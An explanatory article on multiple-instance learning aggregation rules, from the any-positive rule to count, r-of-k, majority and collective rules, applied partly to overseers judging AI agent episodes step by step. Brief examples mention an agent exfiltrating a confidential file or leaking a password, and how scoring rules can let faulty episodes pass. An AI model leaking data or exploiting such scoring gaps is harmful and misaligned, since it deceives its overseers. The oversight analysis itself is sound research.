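# Alternatives to the any-positive-instance rule in multiple-instance learning

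## Bags, instances and the any-positive rule

Multiple-instance learning is a branch of machine learning in which training labels apply to groups of items rather than individual items. Researchers call each group a bag and each item an instance. For example, a photograph can be a bag of image regions, and a document can be a bag of passages. The learner receives all the instances in a bag and one label for the whole bag, which is positive or negative in the usual two-class setting. It has to learn from many such bags how to label new ones.

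Data often come in this form because detailed labels take too much work to produce. Cheplygina, Tax and Loog (2014) point out in *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* that tagging a whole scan as diseased is far easier for a radiologist than marking every diseased pixel. Some users of the trained model will only want labels for whole scans, while others will want it to mark the diseased pixels, even though it was trained only on scan labels. A model that labels scans well may still mark the wrong pixels.

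Most of the theory assumes that every instance has an unrecorded positive or negative label of its own, the hidden instance label. The aggregation rule is the function that turns the hidden labels in a bag into the bag label, which the learner does get. The literature calls this rule a multi-instance assumption, and whoever builds the learner does have to assume one, since the rule does not come with the data. Foulds and Frank, in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, complain that papers often leave unclear which assumption they use.

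### The any-positive rule

The original rule, and still the most common one, makes a bag positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. Dietterich, Lathrop and Lozano-Pérez (1997), in *Solving the multiple instance problem with axis-parallel rectangles*, explained it with a story about a locksmith. Each member of an office staff carries a keychain with one key that opens the supply room. The locksmith wants to work out what shape a key must have to open that door. The staff hand over their keychains without saying which key works, and the locksmith can't try the keys on the door. Keychains from other businesses would help too, since none of their keys opens the supply room.

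Dietterich and colleagues were interested in drug design. A drug molecule typically works by fitting into a cavity on a much larger molecule, and whether it fits depends largely on its shape. But a molecule can take many shapes because its bonds rotate. One with n rotatable bonds usually has on the order of 3ⁿ locally stable shapes, although only a fraction of these have low enough energy to matter. Testing a drug shows whether the molecule is active, but not which shape did the binding. They therefore treated each molecule as a bag and its low-energy shapes as the instances. They tried several algorithms on two small sets of 92 and 102 molecules, which human judges had sorted by whether they smelled of musk. The algorithm that searched for the responsible shapes made correct predictions 89 percent of the time, and the ones that ignored the bag structure did very poorly.

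Let y₁, …, yₙ be the hidden labels in a bag B, with 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The any-positive rule is then

y(B) = y₁ ∨ y₂ ∨ … ∨ yₙ = max(y₁, …, yₙ),

where ∨ is the logical "or". Most papers call this the standard assumption. Carbonneau, Cheplygina and colleagues (2016), in *Multiple Instance Learning*, use the word "witness" for a positive instance, which fits its role: one witness is enough to make the bag positive, and further witnesses change nothing.

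### Why the two labels are not interchangeable

Because a bag's label is the "or" of its instances' labels, a bag is negative only when every instance in it is negative. A positive bag contains at least one positive instance, but its label does not determine the label of any particular instance unless the bag holds only one. In a positive bag of a hundred instances, as many as ninety-nine may be negative. Maron and Lozano-Perez, in *A Framework for Multiple-Instance Learning*, observe that the share of negative instances in a positive bag can be anything short of 100%, and that this makes the problem harder than ordinary learning from noisy labels.

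Misclassifying an instance also affects negative and positive bags differently. Suppose each negative bag holds a hundred instances, and a classifier wrongly marks one in each bag as positive. It classifies 99 percent of those instances correctly but, as Carbonneau and colleagues work out, gets every negative bag wrong. The same mistake in a positive bag doesn't affect the bag's label, which is already positive.

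Swapping the names of the two labels produces a different problem. Suppose we call a keychain positive if it is useless for opening the supply room. A keychain is useless only when all of its keys fail, so the hidden labels now combine by "and" instead of "or". A learner that still assumed the any-positive rule would label a keychain useless if even one key failed, which would include nearly every keychain in the office. Foulds and Frank therefore warn that anyone who applies the rule has to be clear about which label is the positive one.

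### An episode as a bag

When an overseer reviews a long piece of work and gives a single verdict on it, a learner is in much the same position as the locksmith. The work, which we will call an episode, might be a mathematical solution written out line by line, or everything an AI agent did while carrying out a task. The episode is the bag, its steps are the instances, and the verdict is the bag label. The learner does not know the overseer's opinion of each step, or the rule that turned those opinions, if the overseer had any, into one verdict.

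The any-positive rule also covers an overseer who approves an episode only if every step in it is sound. Approval is an "and" over the steps, so the overseer rejects an episode exactly when at least one step is faulty. This is the any-positive rule with "positive" meaning faulty for a step and rejected for an episode. These labels take some getting used to, because in ordinary speech approval is the positive verdict.

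Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, make this translation formally for mathematical reasoning. They want to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning and not only the final answer, without paying people to label the steps. They treat a chain as correct if and only if every step is correct. Once a solution contains an error, the later steps build on it, and it is no longer clear what it would mean for one of them to be correct by itself. They therefore use prefixes as instances instead of single steps. A prefix is the question plus all the steps up to some point, and it is positive if it contains an error.

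The same asymmetry applies to judging multi-step work. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) observes that when a solution is correct, a verdict on the whole carries the same information as labels on the steps, because it implies that every step is correct. When a solution is incorrect, both kinds of feedback reveal that there is a mistake, but only the step labels show where. In work on AI agents, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) assigns each failed run a nonempty, unobserved set of failure-related steps and takes the earliest as the decisive error. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot instructed to place a carrot in a bowl, which may grasp the carrot correctly and fail only when putting it down. Labeling every moment of that episode a failure would mislabel much normal behavior.

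Some overseers apply the any-positive rule with success, rather than failure, as the positive label. An example is someone who asks an agent to reproduce a software bug and is satisfied if any one of ten attempts works. Rejection is then the more informative verdict because it means all ten attempts failed, while approval doesn't identify which attempt worked.

In their main experiments, Jia and colleagues use the correctness of the final answer as the verdict because it is easy to check. But language models sometimes reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and an automatic check then approves an episode that contains a faulty step. Approval therefore doesn't guarantee that every step is sound, and Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the any-positive rule does not strictly hold in these cases. The rule describes an overseer who cares about each step, which a checker of final answers only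 approximates.

### A label that no single instance decides

Other verdicts do not fit the any-positive rule, whichever label one chooses as positive. Foulds and Frank give the example of sorting photographs into deserts, oceans and beaches, with segments of the photograph as instances. For simplicity, suppose deserts contain sand and no water, oceans water and no sand, and beaches both. For the any-positive rule to pick out the beaches, every beach photograph would need at least one positive segment, showing either sand or water. But a desert photograph containing the same sand segment, or an ocean photograph containing the same water segment, would then also count as a beach. No way of labeling single segments prevents this error, because a photograph is a beach only when sand and water occur together.

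An overseer can likewise object to a combination of actions. Reading a confidential file and posting a file to a public website may each be a normal part of an agent's work, but an episode that contains both is alarming. The literature has several other aggregation rules for bags like these. Some require particular kinds or numbers of instances, and others let every instance contribute to the bag's label.

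### Two episodes and two readings of one rule

Even where the any-positive rule is correct, it does not fully determine a prediction. The formula above takes hidden labels of exactly 0 or 1, but a trained model gives each instance a probability of being positive, usually between the two. Another formula, the pooling function, has to combine these probabilities into a prediction for the bag.

The most literal choice is to keep the maximum, so that the bag's score is the score of its most suspicious instance. Maron and Lozano-Perez used another formula, the noisy-OR. It treats the instances as separate, independent chances for the bag to be positive. The bag is negative only if every instance is negative, which under independence has a probability equal to the product of the terms (1 − pⱼ), and so

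P(bag positive) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A model estimates the probability that each step is faulty in two ten-step episodes. Episode A has one step at 0.95 and nine at 0.05. Episode B has all ten steps at 0.40. In episode A, the nine low-probability steps are all sound with probability 0.95⁹, or about 0.630, and the other step is sound with probability 0.05, so the chance that the whole episode is sound is 0.95⁹ × 0.05, or about 0.032. In episode B, that chance is 0.60¹⁰, or about 0.006.

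| Episode | Fault probabilities of the steps | Maximum | Noisy-OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 0.95, nine at 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.968 |
| B | ten at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.994 |

Episode A is much worse than B under the maximum, but B is slightly worse under the noisy-OR. An overseer's model that rejected every episode scoring above 0.5 would reject both under the noisy-OR but let B through under the maximum.

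The formulas disagree because the maximum uses only the worst step, while the noisy-OR combines the fault probabilities of all ten. Which is right depends on how the faults are correlated. Suppose the doubt about episode B comes from one possible misunderstanding of the task, which has a probability of 0.40 and would spoil all ten steps. Then the chance of at least one fault is 0.40. If the doubt instead comes from ten unrelated possible slips, each with a probability of 0.40, the chance is 0.994. Correlation matters much less for episode A, because nearly all of the suspicion comes from a single step. If the hidden labels were known for certain, the two formulas would agree on every bag.

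Process reward models use both versions, but they score how sound a step is instead of how faulty. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct, which is one minus the noisy-OR of the fault probabilities. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes the minimum as the typical choice. The minimum scores a solution by its worst step alone and equals one minus the maximum fault probability. If a system had to keep the better of the two episodes, it would keep A under the product (0.032 for A, 0.006 for B) and B under the minimum (0.05 for A, 0.60 for B). Both formulas assume that each score measures the soundness of that one step. Some process reward models instead estimate the chance of still reaching a correct final answer from that point on. For these models, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical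 Reasoning* (2025) advises against both the product and the minimum, because the estimates depend on one another.

The noisy-OR is also sensitive to length. Ten steps at 0.05 each give 0.40 and fifty give 0.92, while the maximum stays at 0.05. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) measured how the product behaves when a solution loses a step. Seven scoring models rated pools of 32 candidate solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Zheng replaced one candidate in each pool with a copy of another solution with one step removed, and checked whether the top-ranked solution changed. On average, it changed about ten percentage points more often under the product than under the minimum. Some of those changes may be harmless, since the new top solution can still have the right answer.

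## Rules that require certain kinds or numbers of instances

A rule for the beach photographs in the previous section has to involve two kinds of segment. Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer (2003), in *A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems*, defined three aggregation rules for bags like these. An instance's hidden label is its kind, such as sand or water, instead of positive or negative. The bag label depends on how many instances of each kind the bag contains.

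### Presence, threshold and count rules

Let C be the set of required kinds, and let N(B, c) be the number of instances of kind c in the bag B. The presence rule makes a bag positive if and only if every required kind occurs at least once:

y(B) = 1 if and only if N(B, c) ≥ 1 for every c in C.

In the locksmith's story, this corresponds to a supply room door with several different locks. A keychain is useful only if it has a key for every lock, and extra keys for one lock do not make up for a missing key to another.

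The threshold rule sets a minimum number t(c) for each kind:

y(B) = 1 if and only if N(B, c) ≥ t(c) for every c in C.

Foulds and Frank picture a door with several copies of each lock and keys that work only once. If the door has three copies of a lock, the keychain needs three keys for it. This analogy is slightly inaccurate for a master key that fits two types of lock. The key could open only one lock before it was used up, but the formula counts it toward both types.

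The count rule adds a maximum z(c):

y(B) = 1 if and only if t(c) ≤ N(B, c) ≤ z(c) for every c in C.

Foulds and Frank illustrate an upper limit on instances of one kind with a jailer who hates waste and won't let anyone open the door with too many keys of one type. Weidmann and colleagues give a more natural example, in which a bag is one day's orders at a company and each order goes to one department. The day is positive if every department gets enough orders to work efficiently but no more than it can handle.

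The two limits can also be equal. In *Generalized Multi-Instance Learning*, Zhang describes ethanol as a bag of atoms with exactly two carbons, one oxygen and six hydrogens. These numbers distinguish it from methanol, Zhang's comparison, but not from dimethyl ether, which has the same atoms in a different arrangement.

Each rule includes the previous one as a special case. The any-positive rule is a presence rule with a single required kind. A presence rule is a threshold rule with every minimum set to 1, and a threshold rule is a count rule whose maximums are too high for any bag to reach. An algorithm that can learn count rules should therefore be able to learn the simpler ones, but it must infer more from the same labels, because the data don't specify the kinds of instances or the limits on their numbers.

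Because a count rule sets a maximum, adding instances to a positive bag can make it negative, as in the example of the company's overworked departments. This never happens under a presence or threshold rule.

The any-positive rule is easier to learn partly because a learner can rule out any instance it finds in a negative bag. It can't do this under any of these three rules. For example, a photograph of a desert is a negative example of a beach, but it contains sand, which every beach needs. Weidmann and colleagues tested Diverse Density, the algorithm Maron and Lozano-Perez built for the any-positive rule, on artificial data generated under the presence rule. It was at least 99 percent accurate with one required kind of instance, but did so badly with more than one that they left it out of the comparison.

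### Checklists, slips and clarifying questions

An overseer who works from a checklist applies a presence rule, with approval as the positive label. Suppose an agent has to change a customer database, and the overseer approves the episode only if the agent made a backup, made the change and checked the result. The overseer rejects an episode with no backup even if the agent did everything else perfectly.

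The any-positive rule can't describe this overseer, whether we call approval or rejection positive. Suppose the overseer approves an episode with a backup, a change and a check, and rejects one with the same change and check but no backup. If rejection is positive, the change or the check must be faulty, but the approved episode contains both. If approval is positive, at least one step in the approved episode must be enough to earn approval by itself. That step must be the backup, since the rejected episode had the other two, so an agent that made a backup and then stopped work would also earn approval. The overseer rejected the second episode because it lacked a backup, so searching that episode for its worst step won't reveal the reason.

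Another overseer might tolerate a few faulty steps and reject only episodes with three or more. If rejection is the positive label, the verdict follows a threshold rule that requires at least three instances of a single kind, "faulty". If approval is the positive label, the verdict follows a count rule, because an approved episode must have between zero and two faulty steps. A learner built for threshold rules could therefore fit this overseer's verdicts when rejection is the positive label but fail when approval is.

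A count rule with both a lower and an upper limit requires enough instances but not too many. For example, someone who gives an agent a vague task may want it to ask at least one clarifying question but no more than three. They might disapprove of a fourth question even if it is as sensible as the first, so scoring each question for quality would not predict whether they approve.

### When some of the list is enough

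A checklist without exceptions is often too strict. Scott and Zhang (2003), in *On Generalized Multiple-Instance Learning*, developed another family of rules, which treats instances as points in a space of features and compares them with a set of target points. Tao, Scott and colleagues (2004), in *SVM-Based Generalized Multiple-Instance Learning via Approximate Box Counting*, set out the details. There are k attraction points, each of which should have an instance nearby, and k′ repulsion points, which should have none. Let aᵢ be 1 if some instance is near the i-th attraction point and 0 otherwise. Let bⱼ be 1 if no instance is near the j-th repulsion point and 0 otherwise. The bag is positive if and only if

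a₁ + … + aₖ + b₁ + … + bₖ′ ≥ r.

The region around each point is in effect a kind of instance, and under the r-of-k rule a bag must meet at least r of the k + k′ conditions. One task in this line of work was to find photographs that contain a field but no sky, which takes one attraction point for the field, one repulsion point for the sky, and r = 2.

Tao and colleagues explain the use of a smaller r with the example of recognizing a face from the shapes in an image. A presence rule that requires two eyes, a mouth and so on works only when all of them are visible. But sunglasses may hide the eyes in one photograph, and something else may hide the mouth in another. A rule that requires most of the features, but not any particular ones, covers all of these cases.

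In Foulds and Frank's account of the rule, a positive bag must have instances near at least r of the attraction points and near at most s of the repulsion points. These separate limits matter to an overseer because, with a single total, an agent could make up for leaking a password by completing one more item on the checklist.

The r-of-k rule and the count rule overlap, but neither contains the other. A count rule can forbid a kind by setting its maximum to zero, so it can express repulsion points when the bag has to meet every condition. But it can't express "any two of these three kinds". Suppose there are three bags, one for each pair of kinds, and each bag contains one instance of each kind in its pair. All three should be positive, so a count rule has to allow both zero and one instance of each kind. It then also accepts a bag whose only instance is of the first kind, which should be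 negative. The r-of-k rule depends only on whether each kind is present, not on how many instances there are. It gives the same label to an episode with one faulty step and an episode with three, so it can't allow a few slips but reject more.

This argument takes the kinds as fixed. If kinds can be merged, even a presence rule can express "any two of three" by requiring an instance of the first or second kind, an instance of the first or third, and an instance of the second or third. In general, requiring any r of k kinds takes one merged kind for every group of k − r + 1 kinds, which soon becomes unwieldy. A checklist on which any eight of ten items are enough takes 120 merged kinds. Foulds and Frank write that count rules cannot model such cases. Tao and colleagues make the safer claim that doing so is difficult.

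The same group later proposed a rule that covers both families. As Foulds and Frank describe it, each item on the list has a minimum and a maximum, and a bag meets the item if its count for that item falls within that range. The bag is positive if it meets at least r of the k required items and at most s of the k′ repulsion items. This becomes the count rule when r = k and there are no repulsion items, and the r-of-k rule when every minimum is 1 and there are no maximums. An overseer could use it to require four out of five good habits, one of them being to ask between one and three questions.

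### Most of the instances

An overseer may also use the majority rule, which approves an episode if most of its steps are good. This resembles a threshold rule, but the number of good steps required grows with the length of the episode. An episode of ten steps needs at least six good ones and an episode of twenty needs at least eleven, so no fixed minimum works for both.

Kaito, Matsuo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Majority Label*, extend the rule to more than two classes by giving each bag the label of its most common class. One use they suggest is finding the dominant subtype of cancer in a tissue image. In a bag of images from ten classes, this "majority" may make up little more than a tenth of the bag.

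### From step probabilities to counts

Applying any of these rules to a real episode requires a count, but a trained model usually gives only a probability for each step. Ten steps can be sound or faulty in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different combinations, and fifty steps in about 10¹⁵, so adding up the probabilities of all the combinations soon becomes impractical. *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning* (Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) uses a much quicker method that goes through the steps one at a time.

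Let pᵢ be the probability that step i is faulty, and let P(i, m) be the probability that exactly m of the first i steps are faulty. There are two ways to have m faults after i steps. Either there were already m and step i is sound, or there were m − 1 and step i is faulty. If the steps are independent,

P(i, m) = P(i − 1, m) × (1 − pᵢ) + P(i − 1, m − 1) × pᵢ.

The calculation starts from P(0, 0) = 1, since zero steps certainly contain zero faults. Shukla and colleagues illustrate it with three instances that have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3:

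| Steps so far | No faults | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.02 | |
| 3 | 0.504 | 0.398 | 0.092 | 0.006 |

The 0.398 in the last row, for example, is 0.26 × 0.7 + 0.72 × 0.3. The table has about n²/2 cells for n steps, so the time to fill it grows with the square of the bag size. Fifty steps take roughly 1,300 small calculations. Adding the last-row cells for a range of counts gives the probability that the count lies in that range, which is what a threshold or count rule uses. The any-positive rule uses only the first cell, and one minus its value is the noisy-OR.

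A rule that requires several kinds of instances takes more computation because the table needs a separate count for each kind. Each added kind can multiply the table's size by the length of the episode.

We can now return to the two ten-step episodes from the previous section. Episode A has one step with a fault probability of 0.95 and nine at 0.05, and episode B has ten at 0.40. For A, the probabilities of zero, one and two faults are 0.03, 0.61 and 0.29, which leaves 0.07 for three or more. For B they are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.12, which leaves 0.83. The verdict therefore depends heavily on how many faults the overseer accepts:

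| The overseer rejects an episode with | Chance of rejecting A | Chance of rejecting B |
|---|---|---|
| at least one faulty step | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| at least three faulty steps | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| at least half of its steps faulty | below 0.001 | 0.37 |

A strict overseer would almost certainly reject both A and B. An overseer who tolerates two slips would probably approve A, because nearly all the suspicion about A falls on one step, and reject B. An overseer using the majority rule would probably approve both.

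Correlated faults would change these figures, as they did for the noisy-OR. If all of the doubt about episode B comes from a single possible misunderstanding, the episode has either ten faults or none, and all three of its figures are 0.40.

### Training on reported counts

The recursion is also useful for training because its result changes smoothly with the step probabilities. Suppose a reviewer reports that two steps in an episode were wrong, without saying which. Shukla and colleagues would train the model to minimize −log P(n, 2), which favors step probabilities that make two faults likely. If the reviewer reports only whether there was a fault, the loss uses P(n, 0) for a clean episode and 1 − P(n, 0) for a faulty one. For a bag with a single instance, the method reduces to ordinary training on labeled examples.

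The same loss works for learning from label proportions, where the label is a proportion and the size of the bag is known. Shukla and colleagues mention coronavirus infection rates, which authorities typically reported by state or county during the pandemic. Each area is a bag of people, and the rate multiplied by the number of people gives the count of infected people.

Counts can be easy to collect. Zhang, Shah and Raj (2021), in *Training image classifiers using Semi-Weak Label Data*, point out that a listener can count the gunshots or barks in a recording without marking where each begins and ends. The total number of instances in such a recording may not be well defined, in which case it can be labeled with counts but not with proportions. They call these counts "semi-weak" labels because a count contains more information than a yes or no for the whole recording and less than a label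 for every sound.

Their method compares the reported count y with the expected count λ, which is the sum of the instance probabilities. It uses a loss based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model for numbers of events:

loss = λ − y log λ.

The slope of this loss is 1 − y/λ, so an error of one matters more when the true count is small, and more when the estimate is too low than when it is too high. If the true count is 2, an estimate of 1 gives a slope of −1 and an estimate of 3 gives 1/3.

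After training, a second stage turns the expected counts into whole numbers, then picks the assignment of classes to instances that matches those numbers and has the highest total log-probability. Zhang and colleagues built bags from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, because they found no suitable real data. The method did better than models trained on presence labels or proportions, and came close to a model trained with every photograph labeled.

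The two losses treat uncertainty about individual steps differently. Suppose a reviewer reports two faults in ten steps. One model gives every step a fault probability of 0.2, and another gives two steps a probability of 1 and the rest 0. The expected number of faults is two under both models, so their Poisson loss is the same. The probability of exactly two faults is only 0.30 under the first model but 1 under the second, so Shukla and colleagues' loss is lower for the second. Their loss therefore rewards confident predictions about individual steps, though the reported count alone doesn't show whether the model chose the right steps.

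### Learning from majority labels

Kaito and colleagues found a related problem with adding probabilities under the majority rule. Suppose a model gives one instance probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for three classes, and another instance 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. The first instance most likely belongs to class 1 and the second to class 3. But the sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6, so the model assigns the bag to class 2, which is not the most likely class for either instance. A model can learn to predict bag labels this way while misclassifying the instances.

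The Counting Network assigns each instance to a class before summing over the bag. It divides the instance's raw class scores by 0.1, then applies softmax, the function neural networks usually use to turn scores into probabilities. Dividing by such a small number puts nearly all of the probability on the top class, so the sum over the bag is close to a real count of the instances in each class.

The network applies the same sharpening to the counts to produce the bag's label. With an ordinary softmax, the loss would keep falling as more instances moved to the majority class, even after the bag's label was right. That would push the model to overestimate the size of the majority. Sharpening brings the loss close to zero once the right class has the highest count.

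A further step makes the training bags easier by removing some of the instances that the trained network assigns to a minority class, starting with those least like typical members of the majority class. A new network then trains on the remaining instances.

Kaito and colleagues tested the method on bags they assembled from four image collections. When the winning class's share of a bag varied over the whole possible range, the full method classified 64 percent of instances correctly on average, compared with about 53 percent for the best older method. The difference in accuracy on bag labels was much smaller, at 84 percent compared with 82 percent. When the winning class made up at most 40 percent of each bag, the full method classified 50 percent of instances correctly, and the best older method classified 36 percent correctly.

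On the bags with varied shares, most of the improvement came from sharpening the bag prediction, not from counting the instances. Sharpening the bag prediction alone raised instance accuracy from 53 percent, for a model that averages class probabilities, to 61 percent. Sharpening the instance predictions as well added two percentage points, and removing minority instances added one more. These last two changes helped more on the bags with small majorities, where the first added seven points and the second added five or six.

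### Finding the best labeling

An algorithm can look for the single best way a rule could hold instead of adding up the probabilities of all the ways. Hajimirsadeghi and Mori (2015) do this in *Multi-Instance Classification by Max-Margin Training of Cardinality-Based Markov Networks*. They use a Markov network, a model that scores combinations of labels by adding up terms for groups of related variables. Each instance has a term that measures how well its label fits its features. Another term depends only on the bag label and the number of positive instances. An optional term uses features of the whole bag.

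Changing the count term changes the aggregation rule. The term can forbid positive bags with no positive instances, which gives the any-positive rule. It can also require a minimum share of positive instances, and a minimum of one half gives the majority rule. The most flexible version learns the rule from the data by dividing the possible shares into a few ranges and learning a weight for each. Hajimirsadeghi and Mori warn that this version easily overfits, learning chance patterns in the training bags that don't hold for new ones.

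One application was deciding from video whether a cyclist is wearing a helmet. Each bag contains image patches from around the cyclist's head. The tracking software sometimes misses, so not every patch in a positive video shows the helmet, but many do. The any-positive rule doesn't use that information, and a single blurry patch that looks like a helmet can make it classify a negative video as positive.

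Finding the best labeling is fast because the count term depends only on how many instances are positive, not on which ones. For any number k of positive instances, the best choice is the k instances whose positive labels add the most to the score. The algorithm sorts the instances by that gain and tries every k from zero to the size of the bag. It does this for each possible bag label and picks the label with the higher score. Sorting takes most of the time, which grows as m log m for a bag of m instances.

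The verdict with the best labeling can differ from the more probable verdict. In one example, an overseer rejects an episode if at least 30 percent of its steps are faulty, which means three steps out of ten. The gain from labeling a step faulty is the logarithm of the odds that it is faulty, log(p/(1 − p)), with no extra weight for either verdict. In episode B, each step has a gain of −0.41. The best labeling for approval marks no steps faulty and scores 0, while the best for rejection marks three and scores −1.22. The algorithm therefore approves episode B, although the chance of three or more faults is 0.83.

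The most likely labeling of B, with every step sound, has a probability of only 0.006. It scores highest because the probability of three or more faults is spread over many labelings, each less likely. Training can compensate by learning a weight that favors rejection. In episode A, rejection scores 5.89 lower than approval, so any weight between 1.22 and 5.89 would reject B and still approve A. But the right weight depends on the kinds of episode in the training data. The scores are therefore useful for choosing a verdict but shouldn't be read as its probability.

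### Learning the kinds

So far, the relevant kinds of instance, such as "faulty", have been known in advance. Often they aren't, and the learner has to discover both the kinds and the rule from the bag labels. Weidmann and colleagues split this task into two stages, an approach they call two-level classification.

The first stage gives every instance the label of its bag and uses all the instances to grow a decision tree, which sorts them through a series of tests on their features. It weights the instances so that large and small bags have equal influence. Many of the copied labels are wrong, but they are still useful because every positive bag contains the required kinds of instances and some negative bags lack them. Instances of those kinds therefore tend to be labeled positive more often than other instances. The tree tends to separate regions with different shares of positive labels.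 Every node in the tree, including the internal nodes, becomes a candidate kind.

The second stage replaces each bag with a list of how many of its instances reached each node. An ordinary classifier then learns the bag labels from these lists. Weidmann and colleagues combined ten very small trees, each comparing one count with a cutoff. Together, several such comparisons can set both a minimum and a maximum count. The researchers also tried removing instance features one at a time, keeping the removals that improved accuracy.

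They tested the method on artificial bags of binary strings, in which the first few bits determined an instance's kind and the rest were irrelevant. Each training set had 50 positive and 50 negative bags. For comparison they used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with as wide a margin as possible, with a measure of similarity between whole bags. These are the average accuracies for two required kinds, five relevant bits and ten irrelevant ones:

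| Rule | Support vector machine | Two-level | Two-level with feature removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 79% | 79% | 100% |
| Threshold (at least 4 and 2) | 82% | 85% | 100% |
| Count (exactly 4 and 2) | 54% | 58% | 71% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. Without the irrelevant bits, the two-level method scored at least 99 percent on all three rules, so its difficulty was identifying the kinds of instances rather than learning the limits on their numbers.

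Copied labels are less informative under a count rule, because a negative bag may have too many instances of a kind as well as too few. In one set of bags, a positive bag had to contain exactly five instances of a certain kind. To make a bag negative through that kind, Weidmann and colleagues randomly chose another number from zero to ten. Those numbers also average five, so instances of this kind were about as common in negative bags as in positive ones, and their copied labels gave the tree almost no useful information. With ten irrelevant bits, the method scored only 57 percent on these bags, even with feature removal.

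Although the method handles more general rules, it did about as well as Diverse Density on the musk molecules, where the any-positive rule probably holds. It scored 88.7 and 83.1 percent on the two sets, compared with 88.9 and 82.5 percent for Diverse Density.

The first algorithm for the r-of-k rule, GMIL-1, avoids having to guess the kinds by trying all of them. It divides each feature into a fixed number of values and lists every possible box in the resulting grid. Each box gives the bag two yes-or-no features, for whether an instance lies inside it and whether none does. A simple learning algorithm called Winnow then finds weights for these features, multiplying or dividing them whenever it makes a mistake. It copes well with large numbers of irrelevant features, but the number of boxes grows exponentially. If each feature has values from 0 to s and there are d features, the number of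 boxes is

((s + 1)(s + 2) / 2)ᵈ.

With ten values per feature, two features give 3,025 boxes and five give about 503 million.

Tao and colleagues found a way to learn from the boxes without listing them. A support vector machine needs only a kernel, which measures the similarity between each pair of bags. Their kernel counts the boxes that contain at least one instance from each of the two bags. This count is easy to calculate for two single points. On a line with values from 0 to 9, an interval that contains both 3 and 6 can start at any value from 0 to 3 and end at any value from 6 to 9, which gives 16 intervals. With more features, the total is the product of the counts for each feature.

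Counting is much harder for whole bags, because one box may contain several pairs of points and should count only once. Tao and colleagues proved that exact counting is #P-complete, which places it among the hardest problems in a broad class of counting problems, and no efficient exact method is known. They therefore estimate the number by sampling boxes at random. The time this takes grows in proportion to the number of features and to the square of the bag size, and a tenfold increase in precision takes about a hundred times as long. In their experiments, estimates with an error of about 10 percent worked well.

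When the data had many features, the kernel made every bag look almost completely unlike every other. On the musk data, a bag often shared about 10⁵⁰ times as many boxes with itself as with another bag, so Tao and colleagues had to compress the similarities before the classifier could use them. A later version of the kernel also counts the instances in each box, which is necessary for rules that set minimum and maximum numbers of instances.

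Neural networks can learn the kinds and the rule together, without boxes or trees. *Kernel Self-Attention for Weakly-supervised Image Classification using Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Rymarczyk, Borowa and colleagues, 2020) starts from a network that combines instances in a weighted average and learns the weights. That network calculates a raw score for each instance separately, so a 7 gets the same score whether or not the bag also contains a 9. The paper adds self-attention, which adjusts each instance's description according to the others in the bag before the network scores it.

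They tested the original network and a version with self-attention on bags of about ten handwritten digits. A bag was positive if it contained a 9 in one test, both a 9 and a 7 in another, and at least two 9s in a third. Self-attention improved the results under all three rules. In one bag from the test that required both digits, the original network gave a high weight to only one of them, while self-attention raised the weights of both.

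## Rules in which every instance contributes

Some labels depend on the general condition of the bag rather than on whether it contains certain kinds of instance, or how many. Xu (2003), in *Statistical Learning in Multiple Instance Problems*, gives the example of fruit that growers store in batches, one for each orchard. After a few months some batches show symptoms of disease, and the task is to predict which ones from measurements of each fruit at harvest. A few fruits with minor symptoms don't make a batch diseased if most of its fruits are resistant, so the any-positive rule is unsuitable even though disease can start in a single fruit.

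### The collective rule

Xu's collective rule treats the instances in a bag as a random sample. Each bag has its own probability distribution over all possible instances, and the data contain a few draws from it. Every possible instance x has a probability p(x) of being positive. The probability that the bag is positive is the expected value of p(x) under the bag's distribution:

P(B positive) = E[p(x) | B] = ∫ p(x) P(x | B) dx.

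A learner rarely knows this distribution, so it uses the mean over the instances it has:

P(B positive) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The two formulas give nearly the same results for large bags but can differ a lot for small ones. Xu uses the second, which becomes ordinary single-instance learning when every bag contains one instance.

If an overseer checks one step at random and rejects the episode when that step is faulty, the mean also equals the probability of rejection. Few overseers work this way, but the mean also suits someone who judges overall quality and becomes steadily more likely to reject an episode as its share of faulty steps rises. Of the two ten-step episodes from earlier, episode A has one step at 0.95 and nine at 0.05, which gives a mean of 0.14, and episode B has all ten steps at 0.40, which gives a mean of 0.40. Under this rule, an overseer would reject B nearly three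 times as often as A, even though A contains by far the most suspicious step.

Unlike the any-positive rule, the collective rule gives the same result whether we call approval or rejection positive, because the mean probability that a step is sound is one minus the mean probability that it is faulty.

The word "collective" is used inconsistently. Xu introduced it as a broad concept but used one specific model in all the algorithms, and Foulds and Frank reserve the name for that model. Some surveys use it for every rule in which more than one instance matters, including the presence and threshold rules, so a "collective assumption" may not involve averaging.

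### Copying the bag's label

The simplest algorithm for the collective rule is a wrapper, a procedure that lets an ordinary learning algorithm handle bags. Like the first stage of two-level classification, it gives each training instance its bag's label and weights the instances so that every bag has the same total weight. To classify a new bag, the wrapper averages the probabilities predicted for the bag's instances.

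Copied labels distort these probabilities. Suppose one kind of step is faulty with probability 0.9 and always appears with nine steps that are each faulty with probability 0.1. The mean is 0.18, so the overseer rejects 18 percent of these episodes, and the risky step is labeled "faulty" only 18 percent of the time. In episodes with only the safer steps, the copied label is "faulty" 10 percent of the time. The learner can still tell that the first kind of step is riskier, but it greatly underestimates the difference.

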